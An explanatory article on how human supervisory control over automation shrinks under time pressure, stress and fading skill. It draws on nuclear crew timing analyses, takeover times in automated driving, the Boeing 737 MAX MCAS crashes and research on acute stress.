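# How human control over automated systems shrinks under stress, time pressure and high stakes

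## What it means for control to be elastic

Automated systems do much of the moment-to-moment work in airliner cockpits, power-station control rooms and chemical plants, and increasingly in hospitals and offices. In most of these places, a person monitors the automation and steps in if it goes wrong, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. How much protection this gives depends on how much the person can change what the system does. A long line of research suggests that this ability shrinks when time, attention, information or practice runs short.

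Suppose an operator at a chemical plant sits at a console with an override button, and the company has authorised the operator to press it at any moment. For a press to matter during a real fault, five things have to happen in order:

1. The operator notices that something is off, say a drifting pressure reading among forty normal ones.
2. The operator understands what the reading means and what the plant will do next if nobody steps in.
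3. The operator decides to press, which may mean halting production on incomplete evidence.
4. The operator acts, and presses the right button.
5. The press takes effect: the valves close, and they close soon enough.

If any step fails, from noticing a reading to changing the plant's state, the operator's authority is useless. The plant ends up in the same state whether the operator never notices the reading or presses a button with a severed wire. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "pseudo-options" for malfunctioning stop buttons and for workplaces that disregard the person's actions by default. It also describes a case in which the button works but the option to override lasts only a split second, so the person may not manage to press it in time.

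The first four links follow a scheme from nuclear safety. A team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the psychological literature and sorted the mental work of a control-room crew into detecting and noticing, understanding, decisionmaking, action, and teamwork. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a later method for estimating how often crews fail, uses nearly the same five functions to model any human action, and NRC analysts treat the failure of a task as a failure of these functions. The list above doesn't include teamwork as a separate step because it is part of every step. The fifth link is included because the plant has to respond as well as the person.

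If each of the five links holds a hypothetical 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A supervisor can therefore lose a large part of their influence through several small losses, none of them alarming alone.

### Control as a difference

Control over an outcome is how much a person's intervention can change what happens, compared with no intervention. A rough measure is the chance of a good outcome when the person intervenes as well as they can, minus the chance when nobody intervenes. If a reactor would shut itself down safely 99 times in 100 anyway, a flawless operator adds at most one percentage point. If an aircraft will hit the ground in two seconds whatever the pilot does, the pilot has no control, even with full authority over the aircraft. Control in this sense is a capacity that people can use badly,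 as when an operator overrides a system that was working properly and makes the outcome worse.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build a similar comparison into their definition of control as setting attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieving them. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise anyway. They add that control is not binary, which it could not be if it is to be elastic. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree.

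*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a more exact measure of the difference a person makes. It uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to compute the average share of an outcome that comes from the human alone, given what the person and the machine can each detect and do. An operator who only repeats the machine's recommendations contributes nothing unique, however busy the job looks. The model can compare two designs for a weapon system, but because it "ignores temporal aspects", as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, it cannot show a supervisor's share shrinking as the seconds pass.

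People can feel more or less in control than they are. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a follow-up to the ResQu model, therefore distinguishes people's actual share of responsibility, computed from their observed behaviour, from the share they believed they had. Sometimes the feeling is accurate. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a choice. Organisations can still deceive themselves about how much control people have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "illusion of human control", where an overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

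Control also differs from oversight, although laws and company policies often use the words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that people or machines take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance, including audits, incident reports, appeals and liability. An auditor who finds a wrong decision in last month's log has exercised oversight, but nobody controlled that decision. Oversight that aims to prevent failures also needs control, because an anomaly detector that alerts a human prevents nothing unless the human can then intervene. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, count halting a system in real time as a form of oversight. Elasticity mainly concerns control in Manheim and Homewood's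 narrower sense, because only someone acting while the outcome is still open can run out of time.

### A formal definition

Elasticity of control is how strongly a person's control depends on the resources available to them. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2025) introduced the term in *The resource elasticity of control*, borrowing it from economics, where demand is elastic if it responds to price. In their example of a commute, a cyclist's control over travel time is elastic because it depends on how hard they can pedal. A bus passenger who can afford the fare can choose between routes, but having more money doesn't give them any more control.

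They define elasticity as

I(χ; max C).

C is the resources a person puts into an action, such as money, time or effort, and max C is the most they are able and willing to put in. χ (the Greek letter chi) is controllability, the fraction of the available reward that the person can obtain through their own choices. I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. The expression measures how much an observer learns about someone's control by finding out what resources they have.

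Suppose half of all faults leave an operator 5 seconds to respond and half leave 60, and that control is 0 with 5 seconds and 0.9 with 60. To an observer who doesn't know the time available, the two levels of control are equally likely. Learning the time removes that uncertainty, so the elasticity is one bit. If control were 0.9 in both cases, there would be no uncertainty to remove, and the elasticity would be zero.

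The formula measures dependence, though, not the direction or size of the effect. If the numbers were swapped, so that operators did well with 5 seconds and badly with 60, the result would still be one bit. It would also be one bit if the two levels of control were 0.50 and 0.51, because the time would still identify the level exactly. The direction matters because, as Solomyak and colleagues note, extra resources can bring diminishing returns and, past some point, worse outcomes. Measurements of people at work are therefore needed to show that control shrinks under pressure, and that it shrinks enough to be dangerous.

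### The treasure-hunt experiments

To test whether people notice elasticity, Solomyak and colleagues had 264 people play an online game, then repeated the study with 250 more. On each trip, a player tried to reach a treasure worth 150 coins, either at a house, reached by train, or on a mountain, reached by plane. The first ticket cost 40 coins and worked only if the vehicle stopped at the station. A second and a third ticket cost 20 coins each, and each gave the player another attempt to board the moving vehicle by pressing a key at the right moment. A player who bought no ticket or missed the ride walked to the nearest location, which held the treasure on 20 per cent of trips.

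The game took place on planets with different hidden odds, and players made 30 trips on each one they visited. The planets came in three kinds:

- High control that was inelastic: one ticket gave a good chance of boarding, and extra tickets were mostly a waste.
- High control that was elastic: only three tickets gave a good chance.
- Low control: no number of tickets helped enough to be worth the price.

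Walking earns 30 coins on average. At one extreme are planets where one ticket always works, so buying one earns 110 coins and buying three earns 70. At the other extreme are planets where one ticket never works, two work half the time and three always work. Buying one ticket there loses 10 coins on average, buying two earns 30 and buying three earns 70. A player who buys only one might conclude that the planet is hopeless, when the problem is that they bought too few tickets.

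Players bought tickets more often on controllable planets, whether or not control was elastic, but they bought more *extra* tickets only where it was elastic. The extra-ticket result held in both studies. The researchers then compared computer models of how players learned this. One model treated one, two and three tickets as unrelated options and learned the success rate of each. Another tracked the most control a planet could offer and how much of that control required extra tickets. After a failure with three tickets, the first model predicts that players will tend to try one or two, while the second predicts that they will give up on the planet, since a player who fails with the maximum has little reason to expect success with less. Real players mostly gave up, and the second model fitted their choices better overall.

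How much this establishes is disputed. The journal eLife, which publishes its reviewers' verdicts alongside papers, judged the evidence that people learn about elasticity "solid", but called the evidence that this learning is distinct from more general learning mechanisms "incomplete". Reviews of the first version of *The resource elasticity of control* give some of the reasons. One reviewer suspected that controllability and elasticity were two names for parts of a single process of estimating how success depends on investment. Another pointed out that during training the researchers had told players after every 15 trips which type of planet they were on, so the game could not show that people track elasticity unprompted in ordinary life. The researchers accepted that elasticity is a dimension of controllability rather than a rival to it. They also built an alternative model a reviewer had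 proposed, in which players weigh several possible curves linking tickets to success, and it fitted the choices much worse.

That argument is about players' thinking, and the definition holds whichever side is right. The difference between the game and a control room is a bigger problem. The participants were online volunteers spending coins on tickets. Each extra ticket also took about half a second and a carefully timed key press, as the researchers told a reviewer who thought the study tested only money, but that is very different from responding to an alarm at three in the morning. Players also chose how much to invest, whereas an operator in an emergency mostly has to work with whatever time and attention the situation leaves. Applying the definition to operators therefore goes beyond what the study tested and needs evidence from elsewhere.

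### The same dependence under other names

Most of that evidence comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which has examined the same dependence for decades without calling it elasticity. One of its central terms is situation awareness, which means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering association, credits this formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. These three abilities correspond to the first two links of the chain. An operator without situation awareness may be able to act quickly and have working controls, but still not know which way to turn a valve.

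The other central term, the degree of automation, is how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed that designers set the level separately for each of those four functions. A pressure alarm automates sensing and leaves the rest to the crew. A system that also diagnoses the fault, picks a remedy and carries it out has a high degree of automation. The paper warned mainly that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work. It proposed judging a design by its effects on mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking a system less than its risk of failure warrants) and loss of skill, which nearly match the resources on which control depends.

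In a reply to a critique by the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this family may not describe operators of complex systems, and that the models' predictions can clash with what happens in real settings. They wanted the field to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. A dependence that shows up clearly in a laboratory may be weaker, or absent, among trained crews with good procedures.

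### Contraction in minutes and contraction in months

In the classic statement of the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment, but the job hasn't prepared them for either.

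Bainbridge describes two losses that occur over different timescales. The faster one is the loss of knowledge about the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has had no such preparation, and if they must act at once, they act on minimal information. A few more minutes to check and think would help them a great deal.

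Skill fades more slowly, but it can't be recovered in minutes. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so experts who have spent a long time only watching may perform like novices when they have to take over.

Shortage of time, acute stress, high stakes and too many things to watch can reduce a person's control within seconds or hours, and control can recover when the pressure lifts. Skill fades over months, and the loss stays hidden until somebody needs the skill. An earlier alarm or a slower process can give a person more time during an event, but only practice beforehand can restore skill. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the effects of time pressure from a simulator session with a freshly trained crew, but very little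 about the effects of years of passive monitoring.

The slow loss of control through lack of practice also worsens the fast loss during a fault. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator has to wait for feedback after each action, cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from a clumsy correction, and has to take further action to undo clumsy corrections. This takes time and adds to the workload, so an operator who could once handle a fault with a comfortable margin may no longer have any. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response instead of human skill. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the paper advises against building the process.

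## When the time needed exceeds the time available

An operator's margin depends on how much time is left before intervening stops helping and how long the operator takes to notice, understand, decide and act. Nuclear analysts have an explicit method for comparing these two times, which lets them calculate how fast control shrinks as time runs short.

### A timeline for a single action

The IDHEAS-ECA method from NRC places each action on a timeline. The clock starts when the event begins, for instance when the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). Some time passes before an alarm or a procedure step tells the operators to act and they acknowledge it. The system time window runs from the start of the event to the moment when acting no longer does any good, for example because the core is already damaged. The time available is what remains of the window after the delay:

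T_avail = T_window − T_delay

A late alarm therefore costs the crew time even if the plant deteriorates no faster. On the other side is the time needed:

T_needed = T_cognition + T_execution

Cognition covers noticing, understanding and deciding. Execution covers the action itself, including walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing. It also covers the plant's response, so if the crew has to cool the reactor below a certain temperature, execution ends when the reactor reaches it. That typically takes much longer than starting the cooldown.

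Both quantities vary. The time available depends on things like the size of a leak or the level in a tank when the event began. The time needed depends on who is on shift and what else is going on. In an example from NRC, setting up a portable generator takes 30 minutes, but highly experienced staff might do it in 25 and less experienced staff in 40. Failure from lack of time is then a probability, the chance that the time needed turns out longer than the time available:

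P_t = P(T_needed > T_avail) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

Here g(t) describes how likely each value of the time available is, and 1 − F(t) is the chance that the crew needs longer than t. The integral averages this chance over all possible values of the time available, weighted by g(t). Analysts separately estimate the chance that a crew with enough time still gets the task wrong, and they include the effects of hurry on judgement in that estimate.

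### The same five minutes

The integral has a simple solution if both times follow normal (bell-shaped) curves and are independent of each other. The slack, meaning the time available minus the time needed, then also follows a normal curve, and

P_t = Φ( −(μ_a − μ_n) / √(σ_a² + σ_n²) )

where μ_a and μ_n are the average times available and needed, σ_a and σ_n are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve lying below a given value.

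Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and has 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The slack averages 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6. The crew runs out of time if the slack falls at least 2.2 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 1.3 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of time. Its last column uses lognormal curves with the same averages and standard deviations but a longer tail of slow cases.

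| Average time available | Chance of running out (normal) | Chance of running out (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.016% | 0.16% |
| 20 minutes | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 19% |
| 10 minutes | 71% | 71% |

With normal curves, cutting the time available from 25 minutes to 20 adds little more than one percentage point to the chance of failure. Cutting it from 20 to 15 adds about 19 points, and from 15 to 10 adds 51. If doing nothing means certain failure and nothing else can go wrong, the crew's control over the outcome falls from nearly 1 to 0.99, then to 0.80, then to 0.29. Control is barely elastic while there is plenty of slack, but very elastic once the slack is about as small as the ordinary variation between crews and plant conditions.

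The lognormal column matters most where the risk of failure looks lowest. With 25 minutes available, the curve's longer tail makes failure about ten times as likely. The NRC recommends the lognormal curve for the time needed because most crews finish close to the median while a few take far longer, and because it gave the best fit to recorded completion times. *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) found a less consistent pattern in the time students and professional operators took over individual procedure steps in simulators. Lognormal curves fitted some kinds of step, a Weibull curve (another skewed shape) fitted one, and many fitted a normal curve only after a mathematical transformation.

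Analysts who use single numbers miss most of this risk. Comparing the 12 minutes needed with the 20 available suggests that failure is impossible. If the time needed varies but the time available stays fixed at 20 minutes, the normal curve gives a 0.4 per cent chance of failure, less than a third of the figure when both vary. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on the same calculation, argues that the single estimates analysts typically use can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

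The assumption that the time needed and the time available are independent is weaker than it looks. As NRC notes, a crew that works slowly early in an emergency has less time for what comes next and may well be slow again. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two times, the 1.3 per cent in the example rises to 3.3 per cent.

### How long crews take over a ruptured tube

Steam generator tube ruptures are a good test of how much time crews need to respond, because they have happened at real plants and crews also rehearse them. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system, and the crew has to recognise the rupture, then find and isolate the affected generator.

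*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, lists eight real ruptures between 1975 and 1991. In six of them, the leak exceeded 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) a minute, and the crews isolated the generator in 11 to 27 minutes, averaging 18.5. The other two leaked 112 and 125 gallons a minute, and the crews took 40 and 58 minutes. Most of the difference was in the time to diagnosis, which averaged about 29 minutes for the small leaks and about 5 for the large ones.

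An earlier analysis attributed the delay to ambiguous conditions, but Xing and colleagues suggest that operators may have felt no urgency because nothing dramatic was happening to the plant. Two events are too few to show which explanation is right. Either way, a small leak drains the reactor more slowly, so the slowest crews probably also had the most time. Their long response times alone don't show that they had lost control.

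Crews took about as long to isolate simulated ruptures as real ones. In four sets of simulator runs with straightforward ruptures, average isolation times ranged from 13.8 to 19.8 minutes, with standard deviations between 3.0 and 3.6. This supports using simulators to estimate the time needed, at least for an event that crews know well.

Complications slowed crews down and made their times vary more. Fourteen crews in an international study isolated a basic rupture in 15.9 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. In a harder version, a steam line broke at almost the same moment and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the rupture failed. The average rose to 26.9 minutes and the standard deviation to 6.4. Under a hypothetical 30-minute limit, and assuming lognormally distributed times, a crew's chance of running out of time would rise from about 0.2 per cent to about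 28 per cent.

The four crews in a smaller American study isolated the generator in the complicated scenario after 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes. Xing and colleagues exclude the last time because they attribute it to a failure of thinking, which their method counts separately from lack of time. Including it raises the average from 22.9 minutes to 40.8. Excluding it avoids counting one failure twice, but an engineer deciding how long a plant must cope without help has to take that crew into account.

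Adding up the steps of a procedure gives a poor estimate too. One published set of task times for a basic rupture summed to about 5.5 minutes, but the researchers' original records gave an average of 13.8 minutes. The researchers told the NRC team that the published times left out the time between tasks. Familiarity also matters. In another simulator study, with only four crews, operators used to the control room took about 9 seconds per instruction, and operators new to it took 16.

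### How long drivers take to take over

In a partly automated car, the time needed and the time available are both measured in seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the alert, or the critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

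The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes how much the average times differed between conditions, and individual drivers differ more than averages do. In the lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the same researchers, point out that some participants could have taken much longer than these means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Drivers' times also varied more, and so were harder to predict, in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82).

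Some of the variation in takeover time has known causes. In experiments that compared conditions directly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a few studies, they were 1.41 seconds faster with an audible alert than with a purely visual one.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, warn against designing for the average takeover time, because the times are skewed and a sizeable share of drivers need much longer. Older drivers in one group they reviewed, who were reading when the alert came, took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, about four in ten would not respond within the average time, and about one in twelve would not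 respond within 7 seconds, a common allowance in experiments.

That calculation is somewhat unfair to the drivers, because the situation was not urgent. People respond faster when they must. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, takeover averaged 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency and 2.25 seconds in highly urgent ones, and takeovers were slower when drivers had more time. Drivers therefore partly choose how long they take, and a model that treats the time they need as independent of the deadline will overstate how often they respond too late.

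Drivers given little time tend to take over quickly but poorly, sometimes overreacting, according to the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, so an allowance of 2.72 seconds gives the average driver time to start responding but no time to get around the obstacle.

### The response time Boeing assumed

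The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a manufacturer assumes pilots will respond quickly and tests that assumption under easy conditions. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When either of two sensors showed too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle 5 seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

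In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
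- countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column;
- they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches.

On that basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brings less demanding safety requirements. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the testers moved the stabiliser directly, as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that might set MCAS off. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. They did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce.

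On three airline flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading, and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the nose began to drop.

The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost at once and cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

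On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 got further with the emergency procedure. The captain partly countered the first movement about 3 seconds after it ended and fully countered the second, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electrical trim movements, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

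Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board*, for the Associated Press, that Boeing's position was that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The best evidence for that view is the first Lion Air crew, who found the switches and landed. But they needed several MCAS activations and a trial reconnection to get there, so their response was not as immediate as Boeing had assumed. The second Lion Air crew had minutes rather than seconds and spent most of that time reacting quickly enough to each movement, but nothing in their response suggests that they had identified the cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of many simultaneous warnings. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB press release that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it doesn't show how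 much better they might have done.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments to account for every warning that could accompany a failure, to require the same for other airliners, and to alert foreign regulators. It also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require their installation.

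In November 2018, before the second crash, the FAA expanded the emergency procedure to describe the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Regulators grounded the MAX in 2019, and the FAA's November 2020 directive returning it to service required software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The new MCAS acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. Most of the protection comes from the software, which gives a crew that is slow to diagnose the fault much longer to work it out. A US law passed in December 2020 also required new airliner designs certified after 2022 to help crews prioritise their responses to failures. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX versions on condition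 that Boeing made other safety changes.

### Buying time

A designer can lengthen the time available or use better alerts to shorten the time needed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 65 per cent reduction in takeover time and head-up displays with a 15 per cent reduction. The effect of alerts may be smaller, since Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of only 0.58 seconds.

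A car can give the driver more time to take over by alerting them earlier. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. Using the allowances recommended in earlier experiments, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But a driver alerted long before any problem is visible may mistake the alert for a false alarm and ignore it. Very early alerts also slow traffic without making takeovers much safer. Tailoring the prediction to the driver would avoid some unnecessarily early alerts, but it requires reliable sensors and a model that works in real time.

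Nuclear plants go further and remove people from the fastest part of the response. Automatic shutdown inserts the control rods within seconds of a reading crossing a limit, whether or not anyone has noticed. Occasionally it shuts down a reactor for no good reason, which loses electricity and can give the crew a new problem. Xing and colleagues describe a case at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in April 2005, when a false signal of low steam pressure shut down a reactor and started emergency water injection. Thirteen minutes later the crew declared an alert over a safety valve that they thought had stuck open, though it was working as designed. By the sixteenth minute the unneeded water had filled the pressuriser, the tank that normally keeps a cushion of steam to regulate pressure. The crew stopped the injection after 43 minutes.

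Passive cooling gives operators hours or days to respond instead of minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident using gravity, natural circulation and stored water, with no operator action or external power. Gravity and natural circulation move water less forcefully than a pump, so a partial blockage or a pocket of trapped gas disrupts the flow more, and the whole system is harder to test under realistic conditions. The large water tanks also make the building more expensive.

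Regulators can also bar designers from relying on operators to act quickly. Under the German 30-minute rule, a safety analysis generally can't rely on manual action in the first half-hour of an accident, and an American industry standard sets minimum delays before an analyst can count on an operator's response. Operators may still act sooner, but the designer has to automate whatever the plant needs before then. That adds equipment that has to be bought, tested and maintained, and that can start by mistake. Even half an hour may not be enough, since more than a quarter of crews would still be working to isolate the generator after 30 minutes if they moved at the pace of those in the international study's complicated tube rupture.

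## What stress and hurry do to attention and judgement

A crew with enough time can still misread a fault because its members feel threatened or rushed. Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to threat or overload. Time pressure, the feeling of having to hurry, often causes acute stress, but a person can also hurry calmly through a familiar checklist or be frightened with hours left to decide.

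### From threat to fewer options

Within seconds of a threat, the nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the heart speeds up. Over the following minutes, a hormonal response raises cortisol, which frees stored energy. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) describes these reactions as adaptive because they help an animal cope with danger. They are less obviously useful to an operator who has to recognise danger from readings on a screen.

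Stress narrows attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses (the cue-utilisation hypothesis). People stop using the least relevant cues first, so moderate arousal can improve performance by shutting out distractions. As arousal rises further, they start to miss cues that the task requires. Stress may therefore help an operator who needs only one gauge but hinder one who has to combine readings from five.

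Weltman, Smith and Egstrom tested this kind of narrowing in 1971 by telling volunteers in a pressure chamber that they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group on the task in front of them but missed more lights at the edge of their vision.

Stress also weakens working memory, which holds and updates the information a person is using. A pilot uses it to remember an assigned altitude while dealing with a warning, and an operator uses it to compare a reading with its value two minutes earlier. Stress reduces cognitive flexibility too, which is the ability to switch from one rule or way of thinking to another.

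Finally, people consider fewer options. In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at every alternative, and they looked through the alternatives less systematically. There was no time limit, so stress alone must have cut the search short. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a review of human factors in time-critical work, describes people under time pressure as also settling for less evidence before they decide. Stress also makes people more committed to their first choice, which is dangerous if the first diagnosis is wrong.

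### How large the effects are

Shields and colleagues combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups' averages in standard deviations. The table's last column converts *g* into the rank an average stressed person would have among 100 unstressed people, assuming scores follow a normal curve. A rank of 50 means no effect.

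| Ability | Effect of stress (*g*) | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 42 |
| Working memory, high load | −0.30 | 38 |
| Working memory, lower load | −0.05 | 48 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 38 |
| Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | 42 |
| Holding back a habitual response | +0.30 | 62 |

These effects are small, and stress barely affects working memory when there is little to remember. The loss of flexibility is the least certain of the losses because the figure comes from only six studies with 280 participants. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary on the analysis, Dang (2017) disputes how the tasks in the last two rows were sorted, so whether stress seems to help people hold back a response may depend on the sorting.

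A newer meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress* (Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025), found that stress reduced accuracy only in tasks where people had to hold information and keep updating it. Following a developing fault is such a task, so stress may reduce operators' accuracy more than the overall average suggests. Stress did not change people's speed, so a colleague can't rely on hesitation as a warning sign.

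Stress can impair working memory even after the stressful event has passed. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025) report in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* that working memory suffers mainly in the first 10 minutes after acute stress and again after 25 minutes. Shields and colleagues likewise found larger losses when more time had passed since the stress began. A crew that takes half an hour to isolate a ruptured steam generator tube could pass through both periods.

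Laboratory stress is also mild, usually something like a hostile interview or a hand in ice water. Losses in working memory grew with the severity of the stressor, so real emergencies may impair people more than the table suggests. But most volunteers have never trained for the task or the stress, and trained people may be less affected.

*Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 21 young pilots answered technical questions and did mental arithmetic in front of two stern, uniformed examiners. Their average heart rate rose from 79 beats a minute to 98. Another 21 pilots did a relaxed version. In three tasks, all of them then watched a stream of digits and judged whether each one matched the first digit, the previous digit or the one before that. The researchers expected stress to impair memory, but the stressed pilots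 did no worse overall. They did better at matching the previous digit, with 95 per cent correct against 92.

Neither result is strong. The gain was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy, and two groups of 21 people are usually too few to detect a small loss. Shields and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 114 people for a good chance of detecting even a loss of half a standard deviation.

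### The Yerkes–Dodson curve

Textbooks often summarise these effects with the Yerkes–Dodson law, though it is not reliable enough for a manager to use it to set the right amount of pressure. Under this law, performance follows an upside-down U, rising with arousal up to a point and then falling. The peak comes at lower arousal for harder tasks.

In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white passage over a black one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. When the passages were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks generally produced faster learning. When they were harder to tell apart, medium shocks worked best, and the best strength fell as the difficulty rose. Later writers broadened the finding by replacing shock strength with arousal, learning speed with performance, and mice with people.

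The resulting curve is hard to refute because it fits either result unless someone locates the peak beforehand. If stress helps, the person can be placed below the peak, and if it hurts, above it. The curve also treats performance as one thing, but in the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues the same kind of stress worsened working memory and improved the ability to hold back a response. The pilot experiment doesn't fit well either. The curve implies that stress should help most on the easiest task, but it helped only on the middle one (perhaps because the pilots already scored 96 per cent on the easiest). Easterbrook's hypothesis is more useful because it gives a reason for the curve and predicts which cues a person will stop using, which an experimenter can check.

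### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though pilots and accident investigators often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud noise, and it can happen even to someone who knew the noise was coming. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. A slowly drifting reading can surprise an operator without startling them.

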